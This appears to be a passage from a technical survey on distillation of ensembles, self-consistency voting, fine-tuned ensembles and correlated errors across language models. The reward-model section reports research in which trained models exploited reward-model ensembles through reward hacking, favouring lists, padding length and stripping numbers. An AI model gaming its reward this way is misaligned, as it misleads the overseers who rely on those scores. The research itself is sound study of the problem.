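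The digit tests also showed how much the soft targets carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test digits, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they raised its built-in preference for that label. (They chose the size of this correction on the test set itself, so the figure is somewhat flattering.)

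The ensemble result came from speech recognition. Ten networks with 85 million parameters each, differing only in their starting weights, learned to classify short slices of sound from about 2,000 hours of spoken English. The student network had the same design as each of the ten.

| | Slices classified correctly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on labels | 58.9% | 10.9% |
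| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Student | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The student kept 86% of the ensemble's gain on the slices and all of its small gain on words, using a tenth of the computation.

### Why a student can beat a network of its own size

The speech student was the same size as the baseline network and learned from the same recordings. A network of that size could therefore represent the better solution, but training on labels alone had not found it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain this with what they call multi-view data. A car can be recognised from its headlights, wheels or windows alone. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may hide the wheels.

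Their simplest example has two classes with two features each, v₁ and v₂ for class 1 and v₃ and v₄ for class 2. Of the class 1 examples, 80% contain both v₁ and v₂, 10% only v₁, and 10% only v₂. Every class 1 example also contains v₃ or v₄ faintly, as when a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye. Class 2 follows the same pattern with the two pairs of features swapped.

1. A network that trains on labels quickly learns one feature per class. Which one depends on its random starting weights. If it learns v₁, it gets 90% of the class 1 examples right.
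2. Those examples then produce almost no gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network v₂, so it memorises them by their noise. It reaches 100% accuracy in training and 90% on new data.
3. Another network is as likely to learn v₂ as v₁, so the average of several networks usually contains both. With ten networks, the chance that all ten learned the same feature for a class is about 0.2%.
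4. Take a class 1 example with a trace of v₃. The ensemble's scores for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A network that has learned only v₄ gives class 2 a score of 0. To match the ensemble, the student has to learn v₃ too, even though it already labels the example correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version. If a fraction μ of the data shows only one main feature, a single network has a test error of about μ/2, while the ensemble and its student both have at most μ/1000. The theorem assumes a two-layer convolutional network, a very large number of classes, two features per class that are all at right angles to one another, and no wrong labels. The proof uses a truncated form of Hinton's distillation loss.

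In their experiments on real photographs, the students kept much less of the gain. On CIFAR-100, with ten networks in each ensemble:

| | One network | Ensemble | Student | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 40% |
| 28 layers, double width | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 56% |
| 28 layers, ten times the width | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 72% |

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained ten students of each design and averaged them. Averaging would have added nothing if every student had learned all the features, but it added 0.7 to 2.1 points, so the students had evidently missed some.

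Other evidence favours the theory. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave new networks only an eighth of the signals from the middle of a pretrained network, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of their ensemble fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%, as expected if different signals are enough for different members. Distillation also failed where the theory predicts it will. Averaging ten random-feature models, whose hidden units don't learn, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42% to 49%, but a student distilled from the ensemble reached only 39%.

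### The average hides disagreement

Two members that forecast (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same average as two that both forecast (0.5, 0.5), so a student trained on averages gets the same target for both pairs. In the earlier entropy split, total uncertainty is 0.693 for each pair, but disagreement accounts for 0.368 of it in the first pair and none in the second. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) makes the same point that a student trained on the average captures total uncertainty but loses the epistemic part.

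*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trains the student to output a Dirichlet distribution over forecasts, which has one positive number αₖ per label. Its average forecast for label k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum concentrates the forecasts around that average. The student learns the α's that make the members' forecasts most probable. For the pair that disagrees, the best fit is α₁ = α₂ ≈ 0.65, a distribution whose density is highest near both extremes. For the pair that agrees, the α's grow without limit and the distribution shrinks to a point.

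They distilled an ensemble of 100 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last row shows how well uncertainty separates CIFAR-100 photographs from unfamiliar ones of rooms and buildings, where 50% is chance. Uncertainty here means disagreement for the ensemble and the Dirichlet student, and total uncertainty for the other two.

| | One network | Ensemble | Student of the average | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
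| Error | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| ECE | 9.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| NLL | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| Detecting unfamiliar photographs | 75.6% | 88.4% | 73.8% | 83.8% |

The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but only about a seventh of its gain in calibration, and it was no better than an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar photographs. The Dirichlet student kept over half of the gain in calibration and most of the gain in detection, but almost none of the gain in NLL.

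The choice of data for distillation mattered too. Members disagree little on photographs they trained on, so a student learns little about disagreement from them. Adding unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs raised the Dirichlet student's detection score to 86.5%. It also cut the averaged student's calibration error from 8.2% to 1.9%, although the same step did not improve calibration on a third data set, TinyImageNet. On unfamiliar photographs, the Dirichlet students were more uncertain than the ensemble itself. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the members' forecasts form shapes, such as several clusters, that a Dirichlet can't fit.

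The method also struggles when there are many labels. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, found that the loss concentrates on the probabilities of very unlikely labels. They instead summarised the ensemble as a Dirichlet and trained the student to match it, which worked on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and on a translation task with 40,000. For correcting grammar, *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) reports that a Dirichlet student did poorly alone, but that it worked well to take the uncertainty from that student and the predictions from one trained on the ensemble's average.

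### Students with several heads

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, avoid the Dirichlet assumption. Their student has one shared body and a small head for each member of the ensemble, and each head copies its own member. In symbols, ordinary distillation minimises

KL( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ ‖ q )

while Hydra minimises

(1/M) Σₘ KL( pₘ ‖ qₘ )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pₘ is the forecast of member m and qₘ that of its head. Moving the average outside the divergence is what keeps the members apart. Training first fits one head to the ensemble's average, then copies that head M times and lets the copies specialise.

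With an ensemble of 50 networks as the teacher on handwritten digits, NLL was 0.0439 for the ensemble, 0.0465 for Hydra, and 0.0497 for a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction. On rotated digits, Hydra's measure of disagreement differed from the ensemble's by 0.05 on average, and a Dirichlet student's by 0.29. On CIFAR-10 and several altered versions of it, results varied too much from run to run to show which method was closer to the ensemble. *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) criticizes Hydra's two-stage training and rigid design, and the extra data that a Dirichlet student needs.

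Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, argue that copying large members one by one into small networks loses much of the ensemble's variation, and that the Dirichlet numbers are unstable to learn. They treat each member as a random draw from

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · Z

where the student network outputs μ(x) and a short list of numbers Φ(x), and Z is a list of standard normal random numbers, drawn once per simulated member. As logits, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are +2.2 and −2.2, so the pair that disagrees gives μ = 0 and Φ = 2.2, and the pair that agrees gives Φ = 0. One draw of Z applies to every input, so a simulated member behaves consistently from one photograph to the next, which separate Dirichlets don't ensure. The bell curve is still a simplification. About a third of its draws for the first pair would lie between 0.27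 and 0.73, where neither member is.

Park and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than earlier distillation methods on regression and classification, and also claim gains for fine-tuned language models and under distribution shift.

### Students that do not match their teachers

All these methods assume that a student can learn to copy its targets. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that it often can't. They separate accuracy from fidelity, which they measure mainly as the share of test inputs where student and teacher choose the same label. To isolate the copying, they trained students only on the teacher's outputs. On ImageNet, with a student of the same design as each teacher network:

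| Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

Using five teacher networks instead of one raised the teacher's accuracy by 1.9 points and the student's by 0.3. The student was more accurate than the single teacher, which would have been impossible if it had copied that teacher exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the student improves because it learns the teacher's features as well as those its own random initialization leads it to learn.

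Even 88% agreement overstates how much the student takes from its particular teacher, since two accurate networks agree on many photographs because both are right. On CIFAR-100, students trained to copy one ensemble often agreed with another ensemble almost as much as that ensemble's own students did.

Stanton and colleagues found that students disagreed with their teachers on new images because distillation hadn't made them match even on the images it used. A 20-layer student copying one network of the same design agreed with it on 79% of those images after 300 passes over the data and 83% after 5,000. Lack of capacity wasn't the cause, since a student with the teacher's exact design has enough, and doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points. More varied training images helped slightly.

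They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled in a different valley of the loss. At 37.5%, it reached the teacher's valley and agreed with the teacher almost perfectly. So a matching solution exists, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't reach it.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises this account. It varied the amount of training data and found that students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, though agreement again never reached 100%.

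### Does calibration survive?

Stanton and colleagues found that, among students of an ensemble, the one with the highest fidelity to the ensemble was always the best calibrated, even when it wasn't the most accurate. In one test, they trained the teacher on half of CIFAR-100. A student distilled on the other half was more faithful and better calibrated than one distilled on the teacher's own half, but less accurate. This is probably because networks are nearly certain about images they have fitted, so the teacher's uncertainty shows only on new ones. The result favours the approach of Bucilă and colleagues, who used the ensemble to label new data.

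Later work also reports that accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states this for the standard distillation loss and proposes training the student for calibration directly. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) distilled networks on mixup images, which are blends of two photographs. A well-calibrated teacher passed on both its accuracy and its calibration, while the student of an overconfident teacher was better calibrated than its teacher. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) adjusts the teacher before distillation so that it keeps more uncertainty on hard examples. It reports gains on standard benchmarks, though smaller ones when there are only a few possible labels, and leaves tests under real distribution shift to future work.

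*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that student language models were calibrated when trained on the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, but not when trained only on its top choice.

Many students get even less, a single written answer per question. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A single sample makes the teacher look certain of whichever answer was drawn. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that students trained this way underestimate the teacher's uncertainty. Averaging k sampled answers divides the variance of the estimated probability of A by k, so in this example it falls from 0.21 with one answer to 0.021 with ten. The paper also finds that students distilled from the same teacher with different starting weights still differ from one another, so distillation doesn't remove the variation that ensembles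 use.

In text classification, an ordinary softmax student sometimes does well enough. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared such students with Dirichlet students, using teachers built to express uncertainty. With a teacher based on the Laplace approximation, the Dirichlet students nearly matched the teacher's accuracy, NLL and Brier score on three data sets. On one of these, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the ordinary student beat both the Dirichlet student and the teacher.

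Agents that act over many steps are a harder case, because an early mistake can take the student into situations the teacher would have avoided. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher therefore tends to be too optimistic for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that letting the student practise on situations its own actions lead to might help, but none of the work the survey reviewed had tested whether this improves calibration.

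## What changes when every member comes from one pretrained language model?

Few people can afford to train several large language models from scratch, as a deep ensemble would require. They usually take one pretrained model and get their ensemble members from it in one of four ways:

| Source of the members | What differs between them | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | The random choice of each token | Drawing labels at random from one classifier's probabilities |
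| Reworded or reordered prompts | The input | Test-time augmentation |
| Dropout left on | Which units are switched off | Monte Carlo dropout |
| Several fine-tunes | The last stage of training | Deep ensembles |

In every row, the members share whatever pretraining put into the weights, including its mistakes.

### Repeated samples

A language model picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency voting to make use of this:

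1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample many responses to the same question. They used 40, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Discard the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

In one example, the model must find the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

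The probability of an answer a to a question x is a sum over every line of reasoning r that leads to it:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r, a | x)

Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning. Suppose the most likely one has a probability of 0.10 and reaches the answer 40, while twenty others have probabilities of 0.03 each and reach the answer 25. Greedy decoding may well return 40, although the total probability of 25 is 0.60. A vote over many samples would return 25.

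An image classifier outputs its answer probabilities directly, so sampling labels from them and voting would only recover the label with the highest probability. A language model's answer probabilities can't be read off directly, so sampling is the practical way to estimate them. Self-consistency voting is therefore closer to estimating one network's prediction than to combining several networks, and it can't correct the model when its most likely answer is wrong.

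Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions of three equally common kinds:

| Chance that one sample is right | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 41 | Unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions | 58.3% | 58.0% | 63% | 66.7% |

Voting over five samples is slightly less accurate than taking one sample, because the loss on the third kind of question outweighs the gains on the other two. No number of votes raises accuracy above two-thirds.

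On any one question the samples are independent. Across questions their errors are correlated, because a wrong sample suggests that the question is one of the hard ones. If p is the chance of a correct sample, which varies by question, and p̄ is its average, the correlation is

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

which is 0.094 / 0.243 = 0.39 here. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

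N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is another form of the variance formula for correlated averages. Five samples from the model above are equivalent to about two independent ones, and an unlimited number is equivalent to 2.6.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the harm from voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using two small models that don't produce long reasoning. A vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on questions where voting helped were larger than the losses where it hurt. The percentages of questions harmed overstate the problem, since they include questions where accuracy only fell from 5%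 to 0%. They are high mostly because the models' most frequent answer was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions or more.

### How much voting has gained

The original gains were large. The table compares greedy decoding with a vote over 40 sampled answers on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and on the harder part of ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

| Accuracy, greedy → vote | GSM8K | ARC-challenge |
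|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% → 7.3% | 42.9% → 49.5% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% → 27.7% | 55.1% → 59.8% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% → 74.4% | 85.2% → 88.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% → 78.0% | 83.6% → 87.5% |

Voting helped even UL2, which got one maths problem in 25 right, because the answers are numbers and wrong answers can scatter.

Wang and colleagues advise starting with five or ten samples because accuracy usually levels off quickly. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 19.7% with one sample, 24.9% with five and 25.3% with ten. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, so most of the gain from extra samples only made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling.

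*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes these results as close to the case of independent errors, where, by its formula, m samples reduce an error rate e to eᵐ. But eᵐ is the chance that all m samples are wrong, which is much lower than the error rate of a majority vote. For e = 0.3 and five samples, eᵐ is 0.2%, while the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time. The PaLM result is also evidence against independence. If each sample had an independent 56.5% chance of being right on every problem, and the wrong answers were scattered, a vote of 40 would solve nearly all of GSM8K. The actual vote solved 74.4%, so many of the errors must have fallen on the same problems.

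The gains from sampling several answers have shrunk, in percentage points, as models have improved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two Gemini 2.5 models, with another model picking the most consistent answer instead of a plain vote. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times the tokens. Fifteen samples removed four-fifths of the errors, but there were at most ten to remove. On 250 questions that require facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples, which is one extra correct answer. Loo concedes that both tests may be too easy to show where voting still helps.

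### Models trained to reason at length

Developers now train many models to write long reasoning before they answer. Comparing these models with older ones can't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the two groups also differ in training data and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks, at two model sizes.

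To measure how often wrong answers coincide, he used a collision index. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples agree. If four of six wrong samples answer 12 and two answer 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to questions often answered wrongly both with and without reasoning.

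More concentrated errors are harder for a vote to correct, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, where a vote can fail, fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled. Across eight models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight gained 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but removed a quarter of the errors in both groups. Loo's small gains therefore show only that good models leave fewer errors for voting to correct, not that voting has stopped working.

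Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied the errors that remain after majority voting. They gave three open reasoning models 150 competition maths problems and took 16 samples each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among them would have missed the other 57%.

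Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. With a threshold of five or six this rarely changed anything, and with seven or eight it never did. Having the same model write eight programs and then running them worked better. When at least six programs agreed, the replacements corrected 2.59 wrong votes per hundred and spoiled no correct ones. The programs came from the same weights, so a different method can expose some mistakes that are repeated when the model samples more of the same reasoning. However, they caution that they did not isolate the effect of running the code.

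Another idea is to give confident samples more weight in the vote. Althoubi tried seven such weightings, for 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high answer-token probability indicated a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. By the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the preceding text has nearly settled it, so the probability mostly measures how firmly that text led to the answer. Bahuguna similarly found that in Qwen2.5-7B, the answer token's lead over the other options was no larger for correct samples than for wrong samples of the same question.

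### What agreement says about correctness

Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples behind the winning answer rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty. This can fail on the three kinds of question above. With many samples, the vote is right on the first two kinds, with 95% and 60% agreement, and wrong on the third, with 80%. Accepting only answers with at least 75% agreement would therefore reject the second kind and accept the third, and half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

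Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement with 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question, on GPQA Diamond and AIME (competition maths with whole-number answers). The correlation between agreement and a correct vote was positive in all twelve conditions, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent and no more accurate than its smaller sibling on GPQA:

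| GPQA Diamond | Vote correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

The samples came from students on a graduate course who wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding's small rerun with a fixed version and prompt showed the same overconfidence. These models date from 2025 and weren't trained for long reasoning, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models suggested the same. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports 42% to 83% accuracy for high-agreement answers, and describes agreement as graded evidence of correctness rather than certification.

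Members agree on multiple-choice questions partly because of the position of the options. Althoubi reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options.

Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning before they are counted, because "Paris" and "the capital of France" are the same answer. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten samples split 8–1–1 have an entropy of 0.64, and ten that all mean the same have an entropy of zero, even if they are all wrong. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose results Althoubi summarises, drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that were the same in every sample from the rest. Semantic entropy's AUROC, which is the chance that an error gets a higher entropy than a correct answer, was 0.88 for the inconsistent errors and 0.46 for the consistent ones. The second figure is slightly worse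 than chance because many correct answers vary at least a little between samples.

Agreement can still be good at ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. In Althoubi's tests with the smaller Qwen3 model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off, and on the other benchmarks it was 0.81 and 0.87. So agreement can help decide which answers to check first, at least on benchmarks like these. Treating 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right requires labelled questions of the same kind, answered by the same model. When Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on one family of models and applied it to another, the calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on the second family.

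### Different prompts and dropout

Rewording the question is test-time augmentation for text, and the same two conditions apply.

Wang and colleagues compared prompt ensembles with repeated sampling on GSM8K, using LaMDA. One prompt with greedy decoding scored 17.1%. A vote over three differently written prompts scored 18.6%, a vote over 40 orderings of the worked examples scored 19.2%, and a vote over 40 samples from one prompt scored 27.7%. Sampling therefore produced more useful variety than changing the prompt did. Because the prompt ensembles used greedy decoding for each member, the comparison doesn't show whether changing the prompt would help on top of sampling.

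Nitarach tested that combination in a contest with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The system took a vote over eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at a temperature of 1. With the ordinary prompt for all eight attempts, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of prompts, in which some attempts got different instructions such as "try small cases first" or "work backwards", solved 40, 40 and 38. Using any one alternative prompt for all eight attempts usually did worse than the ordinary prompt. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 31 with the same number of attempts, so the choice of model mattered far more than the prompts. Nitarach concludes that more varied prompts make the results worse, but all three mixtures scored within one standard deviation of the ordinary prompt's average.

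Nitarach's explanation for the failure is that the errors were already uncorrelated, with nothing left for varied prompts to remove. The evidence is a correlation estimated separately for each problem, which came out negative all 19 times. However, the formula can't return anything else. With v correct votes out of N and p̂ = v/N, it simplifies to

ρ̂ = −1 / (N − 1)

whatever the votes are. It gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, which are the values Nitarach reports. The contest scores stand, but we don't know from them how correlated the errors were. The correlation that matters is the one across problems, as in the example with three kinds of question.

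Changing the prompt should help most when its wording causes the error. If a model favours option C, 50 samples of the same prompt will all share that bias. Shuffling the options between samples would spread the bias over different answers.

Dropout is harder to transfer. A network trained without dropout hasn't learned to compensate for missing units, so switching some off may mainly damage its predictions. *Asymmetric Duos* describes dropout and similar methods as typically incompatible with fine-tuning.

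### Several fine-tunes of one model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific data set. Repeating it with different random seeds gives the closest counterpart to a deep ensemble, but every member starts from the same weights. Fine-tuning usually changes those weights only a little, so the members tend to stay in the same valley of the loss landscape, unlike networks trained from scratch. According to *Asymmetric Duos*, ensembles of fine-tuned models improve on a single model, but by much less than ensembles of networks trained from scratch do.

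A vote over answers from several trained versions of a model may not beat a vote over repeated samples from one of them. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compared nine answers pooled from several trained models with nine answers from the best of those models. On geometry problems, the pooled vote scored 0.011 higher on the paper's reliability measure, with an interval from −0.013 to +0.035. On a second benchmark, it scored 0.015 lower.

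**Model soups** take advantage of the shared valley by averaging the members' weights instead of their predictions. This would normally ruin networks trained from scratch, because a given hidden unit can do a different job in each. Fine-tunes inherit the same arrangement of units. If the loss L is roughly convex in the region between them, then

L( (1/M) Σₘ θₘ ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ L(θₘ)

where θₘ are the weights of member m. The averaged model is at least as good as the average member, and it runs at the cost of one model. For fine-tunes, soups often do about as well as averaging predictions, though both gain less than an ensemble trained from scratch.

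**Low-rank adapters** reduce the cost of storing many fine-tunes. The pretrained weight matrix W stays frozen, and each member learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the adapter has rank 8, each member adds 16,000 parameters instead of a million. This resembles BatchEnsemble but allows a more flexible adjustment, and all members share the same frozen base.

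### Reward models

Reward models provide the clearest test of how much shared pretraining matters. They are language models fine-tuned to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use their scores to choose among another model's responses or to train that model. The model being trained can learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble should help if its reward models overrate different responses.

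Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch. The copies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on new responses, more so when they came from different pretraining runs. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different runs disagreed more than half the time.

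Combining reward models requires some care because they learn only from differences between scores. The predicted probability that people prefer response y₂ to y₁ is σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt changes nothing in training, so two equally good models can give the same response quite different scores. These offsets don't affect the ranking of responses by mean score, but they make the median or minimum meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

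They then used ensembles of five to choose the best of many summaries. The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Scoring by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds gained more than twice as much as those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it may share some of their errors. A separate judge, PaLM 2, also rated ensembles above single models, but on a second task, helpful dialogue, the two kinds of ensemble weren't significantly different.

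Neither kind of ensemble stopped reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against the pretraining ensemble, about 50% of its responses ended up formatted as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and stripped out numbers. The members all scored these changes as improvements. Training pushes the responses far from the preference data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The ensemble's disagreement is then low where its error is high, which the ambiguity formula allows.

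Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute such ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters reduced reward hacking more than ensembles that shared everything except a final layer. It also cites work showing that averaging the weights of several reward models made scores more reliable on unfamiliar data. Both approaches vary only the fine-tuning, which was the weaker source of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

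### A small partner with its own pretraining

*Asymmetric Duos* avoids a shared starting point without doubling the compute. It pairs a large pretrained network with a much smaller one that had its own pretraining, fine-tunes each separately and adds their logits with two learned weights:

f(x) = a · f_large(x) + b · f_small(x)

The weights a and b minimise the NLL on held-out data, as in temperature scaling. If the small network doesn't help, b can fall to zero, leaving only the large network.

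The tests used image classifiers, so the results are only suggestive for language models. Accuracy improved consistently once the small network added at least 10% to the large one's compute. The pair was also better at separating its correct predictions from its wrong ones, but calibration barely changed because temperature scaling had already corrected the large network. The learned weights were essential because, with equal weights, a very small partner could make the pair significantly less accurate than the large network alone.

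## Do different language models make different enough mistakes to be worth combining?

In measurements published since 2025, models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, and a plain vote among them often scores lower than the best model in the group. Their mistakes differ less than one might expect, since these models are pretrained separately, while samples and fine-tuned copies of one model share their pretraining.

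### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues collected answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they computed how often the two picked the same option when both were wrong.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
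|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

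The random baseline assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is rarely true. Two models with nothing in common could still choose the same plausible wrong answer. This matters for explaining why their errors overlap, but the overlap makes a vote less reliable whatever its cause.

Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this increase could be an artefact. The more accurate two models are, the larger the share of their joint errors that may come from questions with a faulty answer key, where the answer marked wrong is actually correct.

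Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability, averaged over the questions, that answers drawn from the probabilities the two models assign to the options match. The term c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 when they always agree.

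Suppose that two models answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence, and each gets 70 right. Then c_exp is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. The two measures can differ a good deal:

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 15 questions | 9 questions | 60% | 0.25 |
| Models C and D | 25 questions | 15 questions | 60% | 0.58 |

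C and D are a much worse pair to combine because they fail together far more often. The measure that Kim and colleagues used can't show this, since it is calculated only on cases where both models fail.

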